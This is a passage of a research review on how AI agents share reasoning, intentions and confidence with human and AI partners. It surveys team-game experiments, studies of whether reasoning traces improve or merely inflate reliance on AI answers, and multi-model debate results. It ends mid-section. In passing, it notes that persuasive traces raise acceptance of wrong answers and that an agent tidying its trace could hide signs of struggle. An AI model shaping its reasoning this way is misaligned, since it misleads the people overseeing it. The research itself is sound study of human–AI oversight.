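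The Army researchers tested the model in two projects. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, studied a ground robot that works with soldiers on foot. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had people complete missions by giving orders to several kinds of unmanned vehicle. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports on user tests from both projects. As transparency increased, teams performed better and people's trust better matched the agent's reliability.

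*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports that these gains need not increase people's workload. More transparency also raised trust, but trust stopped rising when the interface showed the agent's uncertainty as well.

These results support having agents share more than their goals and proposed actions. But making the agent more transparent also gave people more information, so the gains can't be credited to the reasoning alone. The agents also acted as assistants whose proposals a person could assess before acting. Reasons are clearly useful to someone deciding whether to accept a plan, but someone busy with their own half of the work may not need them.

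### The same robot with and without reasons

Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, tested the second situation. The dissertation is recent, but Verhagen ran this experiment online during the COVID-19 pandemic, with a robot that followed fixed rules. Each of 72 people searched a small virtual world with the robot for eight injured victims, whom they had to bring to safety in the right order within ten minutes. The robot behaved the same way for everyone, but its messages differed between four groups of 18:

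- The silent robot only asked for help when it needed it.
- The transparent robot also reported what it had found, what it was doing and what it suggested.
- The explaining robot added a reason to each of these messages.
- The adaptive robot gave most reasons only once, and sent fewer messages when time was short.

Everyone did the task twice. In one version the person and the robot each had four victims of their own to rescue. In the other they shared all eight, and the robot couldn't carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls, so it depended on the person.

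The comparison between the transparent and explaining robots comes close to testing whether a partner needs reasons. Verhagen found no significant difference between them in trust, workload, understanding of the robot or team performance. People trusted and understood the silent robot much less than the other three, but silence had no significant effect on performance.

Verhagen also paused the game and asked people what the robot was doing and what it had found. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

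| Robot | Each with their own victims | Depending on each other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Explaining | 47% | 71% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |

When the two depended on each other, only the explaining robot did significantly better than the silent one. The 12-point gap between the explaining and transparent robots wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with groups of 18, a study could easily miss a real difference of that size.

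Part of the gap may come from the facts in the robot's explanations rather than the reasoning. Two of the eight questions in this version were about which victims the robot couldn't carry or identify. The explaining robot mentioned these limits whenever it asked for help, for example by saying it was forbidden to carry critically injured adults. A transparent robot that listed its limits at the start might have done just as well.

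Some of the other reasons were goals. The transparent robot said it was moving to an area, and the explaining robot added that it was going there to pick up a particular victim. People left more of the victims they had found to the explaining robot than to the silent one, and Verhagen suggests that this message may be why. People who knew what the robot was about to do could work on something else.

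### Showing people how the agent decides

Reasons attached to single messages explain much less than a full account of how an agent works. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) gave people such an account in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, using Minecraft, a video game in which players collect materials and build things. The robot collected materials and made parts, while the person also had to build a house of 89 pieces.

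The researchers designed the robot's rules by hand as a small decision tree, in which two yes-or-no tests led to one of four actions. People sometimes saw the whole tree with the current path highlighted, sometimes a short phrase giving the tree's current result, and sometimes nothing about the robot's decisions. The tree is a process record in the strict sense, because it produced the robot's actions.

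In a first experiment, 48 people watched recorded play and answered questions about it. Both the phrase and the tree helped them understand the robot's decisions better than no information did. Only the tree made them significantly better at predicting what the robot would do, as a process record should.

A second experiment, in which 30 people built the house with the robot, gave a different result. The 13 slower players, whom Paleja and colleagues call novices, finished sooner with the phrase than with either the tree or nothing. The 17 faster players, or experts, took longer with any information about the robot than with none. Experts took longer still if they saw both the robot's rules for choosing its own actions and its rules for guessing what the player was doing.

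Paleja and colleagues think that experts already had a good enough idea of what the robot would do, so reading about it only took up their time. A larger study needs to confirm the finding, because the researchers divided people into novices and experts after noticing two clusters in how fast they had built the house alone. Even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.

Participants overall still rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations. If the researchers had asked only which robot people preferred, they would have recommended the tree, even though it made nobody faster.

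### Sharing beliefs or intentions alone

Other experiments left out reasons. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025), the agent shared its beliefs about what its human partner wanted. The person controlled a worker who had to walk to one of four stations. A second character, the fetcher, had to infer the station from the worker's movements and bring the right tool. Fewer steps meant a better score.

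Whenever the worker moved away from a station, the fetcher multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. It went to get a station's tool once that station's probability passed 95%. For example, if only two stations are left, at 50% each, one step away from the first reduces its probability to 2.5%. Rescaling then raises the second to 0.5 / 0.525, or about 95.2%, so the fetcher goes to get the second station's tool.

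Amitai and colleagues recruited 313 people and analysed the results of 279. One group always saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible, another could see them by pressing a button, and a third never saw them. The average number of steps was almost identical across the groups (*F* = 0.036, *p* = 0.965). *F* compares the variation between groups with the variation within them and averages about 1 when the groups don't really differ. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how long they took, how demanding they found the task or how satisfied they were.

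People's comments did differ. Among those who never saw the fetcher's beliefs, 36% said its behaviour confused them, while 49% of those who always saw its beliefs described deliberately trying to influence it. Amitai and colleagues conclude that sharing beliefs improved how people experienced the collaboration. The comments are weaker evidence than the scores, because ChatGPT sorted them into themes and one researcher checked the result. The satisfaction questionnaire showed no significant effect.

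The lack of any effect on performance makes sense in this game, because the worker already knew the goal and the fetcher's movements showed most of what it believed. When the fetcher was unsure, it waited or headed for common ground. Across the groups, 65% of people worked out that the fetcher was responding to the worker's direction. The fetcher never gave its reasons for considering a station possible, so the experiment can't show whether reasons would have helped more than beliefs.

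An agent's intentions might be more useful, because a partner can't always infer them. In *Trusting Artificial Agents* (2023), Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian had 60 people play a version of the cooking game Overcooked with an agent that used a simple planning algorithm. Half of them saw the agent's intentions at three scales, from its overall goal to its next movement. Everyone played 50 rounds of 50 seconds.

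People who saw the agent's intentions trusted it more and thought it contributed more to the team. They also pressed fewer keys, but their scores were no better (*p* = 0.370). People who did more of the work themselves and gave the agent less credit tended to score higher, and Le Guillou and colleagues infer that acting alone in this kitchen was more efficient than coordinating. Sharing intentions thus made people trust the agent more when they had little reason to rely on it more, which is what Chen and colleagues warned against. Verhagen similarly found that knowing what the robot was doing predicted how well a team performed, but trust did not.

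The agents in both games used methods that researchers had programmed directly. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) instead used an agent that had learned to play Overcooked by trial and error. One part, the manager, chose among twelve subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another part carried them out. The manager's choice also determined the explanation, for example "I want to put onion in pot", so the explanation was faithful, but it stated an intention without giving a reason.

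In a pilot, people found a constant display of these choices overwhelming because the manager chose again at every moment of the game. Fernandes and Sardinha then showed messages only when they mattered for coordination, such as when the person was in the agent's way, and kept them at least six seconds apart. Even so, the manager sometimes changed its choice halfway through a subtask, and the agent then did something other than what it had just announced.

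The 38 participants were mostly experienced gamers. Those without messages scored 125 points on average and those with text or spoken messages scored 114, but the difference wasn't significant. A study would need about 60 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. People who heard the messages improved fastest from round to round, by 11.2 points compared with 5.4 without messages, but that difference wasn't significant either. Several people in the text group didn't notice the messages until later rounds.

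Older experiments also suggest that sharing information beyond goals doesn't always help. Verhagen reviews research, mostly on teams of only artificial agents, that uses a game in which a team delivers coloured blocks in a set order. Li, Sun and Miller found that when the task required joint actions, sharing goals alone worked better than sharing both goals and knowledge of the world. Harbers and colleagues found that explanations of an agent's behaviour improved people's experience but not always the team's results.

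### Explaining only when the two minds differ

An agent that speaks constantly takes up its partner's attention, so it would help if it could tell when the partner had misunderstood something. Gao, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, built a cooking robot that tried to do this. The robot works out the best way to divide the work and watches whether the person seems to be following the same plan. It updates the probability that the person has a given plan in mind by the rule

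new probability ∝ e^(−*d*/*T*) · *λ*ⁿ · old probability.

Here *d* measures how far the person's movements differ from those the plan would lead to, *T* is a constant, and *n* is the number of times the robot has already explained this plan. *λ*, which is greater than 1, sets how much each explanation counts.

Suppose the robot wants the person to fetch a plate, but the person may be going for more lettuce. Both plans start at 50%, and *T* is 1. If the person's movements fit the lettuce plan perfectly (*d* = 0) and the plate plan poorly (*d* = 2), the probability of the plate plan falls to 12%. If the robot had already explained the plate plan once and *λ* were 3, the same movements would lower it only to 29%. When the probability of the robot's own plan falls below a threshold, the robot states its current goal and action and what it expects the person to do. It also shows pictures of what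 the actions will change, but doesn't argue that its plan is the fastest.

Gao and colleagues tested this on a game in which a team made two orders of apple juice, and analysed the results of 27 people. Ten worked with this robot, ten with a robot that explained whenever the person had done nothing for 9.3 seconds, and seven with a robot that never explained. People with the first robot finished the first order faster than people without explanations (*p* = 0.044), but the test across all three groups wasn't significant (*p* = 0.152). The groups didn't detectably differ on the second order, presumably because everyone had learned the task by then.

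People found the robot that modelled their plan more helpful than the one that waited for a pause, but they weren't significantly faster with it. The experiment therefore only weakly supports timing explanations by modelling the listener. It also can't separate the effect of explanation from that of instruction, since the robot told beginners what to do next.

Model reconciliation corrects only the beliefs that make a plan look wrong. If researchers supply the person's beliefs themselves, they don't have to infer what the person thinks. In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated search-and-rescue robot whose human commander had an out-of-date map. They first asked 22 people to play the robot and justify its routes by correcting the commander's map. Twelve had no limit on how much to say, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. The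 researchers told the other ten to use as little information as possible, and most of that group's explanations contained only the corrections needed to make the route look best.

Another 27 people played the commander. They earned 50 points for correctly judging whether a route was the best one, lost 20 for a mistake, and could buy an explanation for 5. Those who bought one overwhelmingly judged correctly. But everyone could buy explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have judged without that option.

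About a third of the time, people paid for an explanation even when the robot's route was already the best on their own map, so in theory they had nothing to learn. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to a scoring system that encouraged caution and partly to people planning imperfectly. The second cause also explains the difficulty of the twelve rooms, where a person has all the facts but can't see what follows from them. Some of the people who played the robot seem to have anticipated this, because they not only corrected the map but also compared the costs of other routes.

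The robot could also avoid explaining by taking the route the commander expected. That route had an average cost of 16 units, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best route with an explanation of two or three facts, and 8.5 for a compromise route with an explanation of one fact.

In all the experiments above, the agent explained and the person adjusted. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also lets the person correct the robot, an arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. If the user asks why the robot can't pick up the greenish cup, a language model compares the question with the robot's lists of known objects, objects in view and possible actions. It might answer that the robot doesn't see the cup. If the robot wrongly believes that a microwave is closed,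 the user can say that it is open, and the system changes the robot's belief.

The user's question supplies much of the context here, so the robot doesn't need a complete model of what the user believes. Besch and colleagues tested the accuracy of the robot's answers on 40 recorded situations and propose a user study as the next step. The system was always right about missing objects, and right 79% of the time about why an action wasn't possible. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's lists, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its Ikea product name. Adding a small dictionary of these names raised the 79% to 92%.

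### What small games leave out

The games do measure well how much attention an agent's messages take up. Short messages slowed down experienced Minecraft players, and Overcooked players found constant updates overwhelming. A coding agent has far more to report after six hours than a robot that fetches onions, so choosing what to share probably matters even more in open-ended work. The games also show repeatedly that people can trust or like an agent more without working any better with it.

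These experiments are much less suited to showing the benefits of reasoning. Verhagen's robot never misidentified a victim, and Gao and colleagues treated their robot's plan as correct by definition. A partner who reads an agent's reasons can catch a false belief or a missing fact, but this can't improve the score if the agent makes no such mistakes. Most of the reasons were also only one step long, such as searching a room to find a victim, so a partner could understand the action without having the reasoning explained.

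Time pressure also favours short messages. A player who spends ten seconds reading loses a fifth of a 50-second round, while someone deciding whether to migrate a database tonight can spare ten minutes. Most of the games score speed or the number of dishes. A team might finish the migration quickly and still lose a customer's records, so whether the partner notices that the agent is wrong matters more than speed.

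Above all, the designers had chosen most of the context for the explanations. Verhagen's robot had 14 kinds of message, the Overcooked manager had twelve subtasks, and the fetcher had four stations to consider. Players also couldn't ask "why this rather than that?" Verhagen considered contrastive explanations but left them out because they would have made the messages much longer. A partner who asks why the agent advises waiting instead of making a new backup is asking for a contrastive explanation.

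## Experiments on receiving an answer with or without its reasoning

Unlike the designers of the team games, other researchers deliberately include an AI's mistakes. They give people a mix of right and wrong AI answers and vary whether each answer comes alone or with a confidence level, a reasoning trace or an argument.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether adding explanations to an AI's answers helps people more than showing its confidence alone. People classified reviews as positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as the words that most influenced the answer. The explanations did not improve people's results more than confidence alone did, but they made people more likely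 to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, and neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly changed this. Because these results are averages, explanations may still help in some tasks. The experiments also predate language models that write long reasoning traces.

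Seeing a model's confidence can help people if that confidence is calibrated. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to guess whether particular Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. A control group worked alone and got 78.0% right. The others had help from a model that was right 80% of the time. Those who saw only its answers got 79.0% right, and those who also saw its confidence got 82.5%. Only the group that saw the model's confidence did significantly better than the control group, but the researchers did not test the two assisted groups against each other.

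They also chose the model's mistakes so that its confidence was high in half of them. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who also saw the confidence were less likely to follow the model when it was wrong with low confidence, but more likely to follow it when it was wrong with high confidence. Nobody saw any reasoning, so the experiment only compares showing an answer alone with showing an answer and its confidence.

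### Why agreement is a poor measure

An experimenter who measures only how often people agree with an AI may draw the wrong conclusion about reasoning. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 recommendations, 60 right and 40 wrong. The table shows what the agent's partner might do, with invented numbers.

| Invented example | Answer only | Answer with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 60 | 48 | 54 |
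| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 40 | 12 | 26 |
| Recommendations accepted, out of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Right ones accepted plus wrong ones rejected | 76 | 68 |

When the partner receives the reasoning along with the answer, agreement rises from 60 to 80, but appropriate reliance falls from 76 to 68. Reliance falls because the partner accepts 6 more correct recommendations but also 14 more wrong ones.

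The overall score also depends on how often the agent is wrong. In the example, reasoning raises the partner's acceptance of right recommendations from 80% to 90%, and of wrong ones from 30% to 65%. If the agent were right 90 times out of 100, reasoning would raise the score from 79 to 84.5, even though the partner would accept more than twice as many mistakes. An experiment in which half of the answers are wrong can therefore favour a different format from one in which a tenth are wrong, so researchers need to report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. A partner must also consider how serious each kind of error is, since wrongly going ahead with a migration may destroy the data, while wrongly postponing it may mean a day's delay.

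### Reasoning and knowledge that only the person has

A partner often knows something the agent doesn't, such as the existence of a new backup. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning makes people neglect such knowledge. They preregistered the experiment and recruited 752 people to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. Good hires were defined by a formula that used all three ratings and gave personality fit the most weight.

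Everyone judged 40 candidates, using ten past hiring decisions as a guide. For the first 20 candidates, people saw only the ratings for education and experience, as the AI did. For the other 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI could not see it. For each candidate, people made their own decision, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned money for every correct decision but never learned which ones were correct.

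One group saw only the recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. A second group also read one line of reasoning leading to it, and a third read three lines. This design isolates the effect of reasoning unusually well because participants had already seen every rating and past decision that the AI used, so the reasoning gave them no new facts.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
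| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement when people also knew personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing personality fit, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Reasoning raised agreement with the AI most when people had a good reason to disagree. When people knew the personality fit and the AI did not, both brief and extensive reasoning significantly increased agreement, and this extra knowledge improved people's accuracy significantly less than it did without reasoning. Brief reasoning had about as much effect as extensive reasoning, which suggests that people responded more to seeing some reasoning than to the number of arguments.

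"Crowds out" is a strong description of these results, because people who saw reasoning still gained at least 15 of the 18.2 points that the others gained. Chen, Gao and Liang note that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information, so some of the shortfall may come from having less room to improve later. The smaller gain is still worrying because it appeared even though people knew exactly which fact the AI lacked and had already decided for themselves. A partner in a six-hour task may not know what the agent has missed.

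Participants also couldn't reply to the AI. A hiring manager who could say "this candidate interviewed badly" might have received a revised recommendation. Chen, Gao and Liang suggest testing conversations in which people can ask whether the AI considered a particular factor, or in which the AI asks them what they know.

### Traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several things an AI could show with its answer. The problems were in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and came from a very competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Participants had finished high school, so most could follow the subject but not solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

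Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer, another saw the full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups read text that a different model had written afterward. One read an argument that the answer was correct, and the other read arguments for and against it.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
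| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 49.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 42.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" because they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Their results fit this description better for one-sided arguments, which made people accept more right and wrong answers. Traces made people accept many more right answers but hardly changed how many wrong ones they rejected. People who saw traces were correct 60.4% of the time, the same as those who saw both sides, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer.

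The paper also describes arguments for and against an answer as the only format that improved judgements of both right and wrong answers, but in the table summaries improved both too, though by less. None of the differences in the last column is large enough to be sure of. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point gap between the first and last rows is only about one standard error, which chance could easily produce. The increase of about 15 points in how often right answers were accepted with a trace is stronger evidence, though a larger study should repeat it.

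People seem to have used the quality of a trace as a clue to whether the answer was correct. When they found a trace helpful, they judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of these judgements were right. When they found it unhelpful, they judged the answer correct only 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of these judgements were right. People may therefore have taken a confusing trace as a sign that the model was struggling. An agent that tidied its trace before showing it could remove that sign.

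People were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. A different model wrote the one-sided arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had finished, yet people rated them as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for traces. Traces can also be unfaithful, but they come from the model that gave the answer.

This design also isolates the effect of reasoning, because one group saw the answer alone. But Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who couldn't verify the answers, so the results show how people respond to reasoning they can read but mostly can't check. That situation is common for a manager reading an engineer's log, but less common for another engineer.

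### Making the reasoning easier to read

If long traces are hard to check, shorter or better organised ones might work better. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate four kinds of reasoning about questions such as which events happened at the same time. One group read raw traces from DeepSeek-R1. The others read summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or short, correct-by-construction traces that a program had built from the relevant facts.

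On a five-point scale, people rated the raw traces 3.46 for how well they could follow each step, compared with 4.54 for summaries and 4.84 for verified traces. They also found the raw traces more mentally demanding, rating them 4.65, compared with 2.87 for summaries and 2.31 for verified traces. But when the researchers trained smaller models on each kind of text, the raw traces produced the highest accuracy in three of the four models. The text that is most useful for training a model may therefore be a poor explanation for a person.

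Participants rated explanations and didn't have to decide whether to rely on an answer. Every group was also shown reasoning, so there was no comparison with answers alone. The experiment supports giving people a summary instead of a raw trace if they have to read one, but it doesn't show that either leads to better decisions.

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured decisions as well as ratings. People had to find and correct a language model's mistakes in solving arithmetic word problems. The new format split each solution into steps that a reader could check separately. Each step stated its goal, assumptions and result, and clicking it highlighted the earlier steps it relied on. If a reader corrected a step, the model kept the steps before it and redid the rest.

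Each person checked two right and two wrong solutions. After exclusions, 37 people had used the new format and 43 had read ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

| | New format | Ordinary reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ease of use, from 1 to 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Mistaken solutions successfully corrected | 36% | 60% |

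The differences in ratings were significant, but those in performance were not. The last row covers only people who had recognised at least one mistake, 13 with the new format and 24 with the ordinary one, so it is a very rough estimate. Still, the results give no evidence that the format people preferred helped them find errors.

Length is a likely reason. This model's solutions in the new format were about three times as long as its ordinary ones, partly because each step repeated the information needed to check it. Most adults can also solve a school arithmetic problem themselves, possibly faster than they can inspect a long solution. Schröppel included no group that saw only answers, so the study can't show whether either kind of reasoning was better than none.

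### Language models as receivers

An agent's partner may be another AI agent. Researchers study this mostly through debates, in which several language models answer a question, read one another's responses and answer again. Models might make better use of reasoning than people do, because they don't get tired of reading. But most debate experiments send answers and reasoning together, so researchers can't tell which of the two had the effect.

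*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) is an exception. It compares models that reconsidered a question alone, models that saw only their peers' answers, and models that also saw the peers' full reasoning. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond and from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test that covers many subjects.

| What the model saw before answering again | Changed its answer on MMLU-Pro | Changed its answer on GPQA-Diamond |
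| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from its peers | 37.0% | 39.2% |
| Peers' answers | 46.9% | 46.5% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 51.1% |

Most of the changes in answers would have happened without any peers. Seeing peers' answers raised the rate of change by seven to ten percentage points, and seeing their reasoning raised it by about four more. Someone who compared only the first and last answers would have credited the debate with changes that came from asking the question twice. The design isolates the effect of reasoning, but these rates count changes in either direction, so they don't show whether reasoning made the answers better.

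Seeing one another's confidence had no significant effect on models' accuracy in debates where they already exchanged reasoning. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave teams of models puzzles in which they had to work out which characters always tell the truth, always lie or may do either. In some debates, the models could see one another's confidence. The estimated effect on final accuracy was 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7. Since reasoning was always available, this doesn't show what effect confidence would have without it.

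Debate itself appeared to help a lot. On puzzles with four characters, teams solved 17.3% before the debate and 69.3% after it. A stronger model sometimes broke ties, but individual models also improved, from 35.3% to 77.1%. But the debate took the models through each puzzle one character at a time, and Wu, Li and Li didn't compare it with giving a single model the same amount of extra work, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking longer rather than from reading other models' arguments.

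How well a model used those arguments depended on its ability, as a sound argument is of limited use to a partner who can't tell it from an unsound one. When most of the team was wrong about a character, two of the stronger models still reached the right answer 34.4% and 30.0% of the time, while one weaker model did so only 3.6% of the time.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate could also make results worse. They tested ten combinations of three small models on common sense, general knowledge and school arithmetic. In each case, they compared a majority vote on the models' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate.

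| Task | Combinations that improved | Combinations that got worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common sense | 0 | 10 |
| General knowledge | 3 | 7 |
| Arithmetic | 6 | 4 |

The largest drop, on general knowledge, was from 40.0% to 28.0%. Overall, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, especially when no other model agreed with them. Telling them to maximise a reward for correct answers did not reliably prevent this. All three models are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the drops is a poor guide to how today's agents would behave.

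Debate may have helped more where the models could test what they read, although the experiments didn't vary this directly. A model can check an arithmetic argument by redoing one multiplication. But one of the common-sense questions asks whether a product that doesn't last has a reputation for "wearing out" or "falling apart", and no step in an argument would settle that. Wynn and colleagues also sent answers and reasoning together, so the harm could have come from seeing that the others disagreed.

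### Debates without a right answer

When a question has no right answer, researchers can still measure whether an exchange changes anyone's position. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had recent models discuss 50 questions from international opinion surveys. Each model chose one of the listed answers, wrote a paragraph defending it, and then exchanged arguments with one or two other models. Qian instructed the models to look for common ground in some turns and to test every position hard in others.

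Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of turns under friendly instructions and 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet at the end of the debate, they still chose their original answer in 92% to 97% of cases. Qian then secretly told some models to oppose whatever their partner had written. The partners changed their answers 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates.

Part of this stability may come from having stated a position. For one open model, the probability of its chosen answer was 45.9% before the discussion and 93.0% once the text it read included its own first answer. Qian found that the other model's arguments weakened this model's support for the wording of its earlier position, compared with neutral filler of similar length. Because the filler contained neither an answer nor reasoning, the comparison shows the effect of receiving an argument, but not the effect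 of adding reasoning to an answer.

These questions are open-ended only in that they have no correct answer. The possible answers came from a list, and every model had the same information. Qian suggests that debate would have more effect if the models had different information or tools, as a coding agent and its partner usually do.

Access to evidence also mattered more than the form of the discussion in Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They ran 7,300 tasks, including medical questions, finance and programming, and analysed 3,211 multi-round debates that ended with a wrong answer. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, letting the models retrieve information cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three models to seven made no significant difference.

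The analysis found a failure to recover from errors in 94.9% of the failed debates, but a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Errors of reasoning were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but agents stuck to a wrong interpretation of the problem in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones.

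Agents who were right but in the minority changed the group's answer in 5.8% of debates, while the group overrode them in 13.5%. Pitre and colleagues also found that agents became more confident even when they were wrong, and advise against using agents' stated confidence to decide when to end a debate. The experiments did not separate answers from reasoning, so correct minorities may have lost because their arguments were weak or because they were outnumbered.

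### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that explanations improve people's decisions only if they help people verify the AI's answer. This explains much of the evidence above. Reasoning helps when using it to check an answer takes less effort than working the answer out again, as when an agent supplies the factors of a large number. A receiver who can't check the answer can only judge how convincing the reasoning sounds, and one who can easily redo the work wastes time reading the reasoning.

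Palod and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with each problem, which gives a rough test of this idea. People who said they knew the answer immediately judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly when they saw only the answer, but 63.6% when they also saw a trace. People who thought they could solve the problem with more time judged 47.4% correctly without a trace and 61.7% with one. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem also did better with a trace (58.9%, compared with 46.7% without). The idea doesn't predict this last result unless a trace let them check some steps or notice that the model was struggling. The groups were small and self-selected.

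Links to evidence may make an answer easier to check than an argument does, because a source lets the reader compare a claim with something the model didn't write. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones.

In the migration case, the partner might need an hour to repeat the agent's analysis. Reading a forty-page trace would take even longer. But the agent could show the log entry with the date of the last backup and the name of the table that has changed since. Checking those takes a minute or two, and an engineer can probably see without help why they are a reason to wait. This evidence would not be enough to show that no safe way exists to go ahead tonight.

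Even an easy check covers only what the agent has written down. The AI in the hiring experiment could argue soundly from education and experience, and checking every step would not have revealed that it knew nothing about personality fit. A partner still has to compare the agent's list of facts with their own, which is much easier with two supporting beliefs than with forty pages of reasoning.

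## Surveys and observation of what people want explained

People explain deliberate actions differently from accidents. "Maria took the bus because she thought it would rain" gives a reason, and "Maria slipped because the step was wet" gives a cause. In the psychologist Bertram Malle's theory, reasons are the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act deliberately, while causes explain what happens unintentionally. Desires are usually easier to guess than beliefs. Anyone who sees Maria at the bus stop knows that she wants to go somewhere, but not what she thinks about the weather. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf propose that robots should also explain deliberate actions by giving reasons. They add that people don't want to hear every belief, goal and rejected option a robot has tracked, so it has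 to choose which ones to mention.

### When a household robot should explain itself

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, surveyed 33 students and academics about a kitchen robot. A belief-desire-intention robot runs on explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Each scenario described a task and something unexpected the robot did. In one, the user asks the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, but it drives straight past the cups to the dishwasher.

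People were more likely to want an explanation the more the action surprised them. Each point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds by 3.3 (95% interval 1.9 to 5.6). The fitted formula predicts that about 42% of people who weren't surprised at all would want an explanation, compared with 89% of those in the middle of the scale. The interval is probably too narrow, because the 33 people gave 120 answers and an ordinary regression treats these as independent. The scenarios included no routine actions for comparison.

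Participants then rated six kinds of explanation.

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness, from 1 to 5 |
| --- | --- |
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| A high-level goal | 1.59 |
| A specific action | 1.53 |

Wang and colleagues turned these preferences into a rule with two parts. To decide when to explain, the robot keeps a list of the actions a person would expect after each action. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list, so it explains each sequence only once.

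The robot uses the structure of its plans to decide what to say. Each plan has a trigger, a series of steps, and a context condition that must hold before the robot adopts the plan. The robot collects the context conditions of the larger plans that its current plan serves, and looks ahead for the first step that will change one of them. It then reports those conditions and the steps up to that point. In the kitchen, the robot can say that it is going to the dishwasher first because the door is closed (the condition) and it intends to open it (the step).

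This is a supporting belief with an intention, and it is faithful because the condition helped select the plan. But the rule works only because a designer has already written the robot's plans and their context conditions, which supply most of the explanation context. A coding agent built on a language model has no such library of plans, so the rule would have nothing to look up. For example, nobody wrote a plan called "postpone the migration" with the condition "the backup is more than a day old". Wang and colleagues ran the rule in a simulated household and have not yet tested it on users.

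### Purposes, mechanisms and counterfactuals

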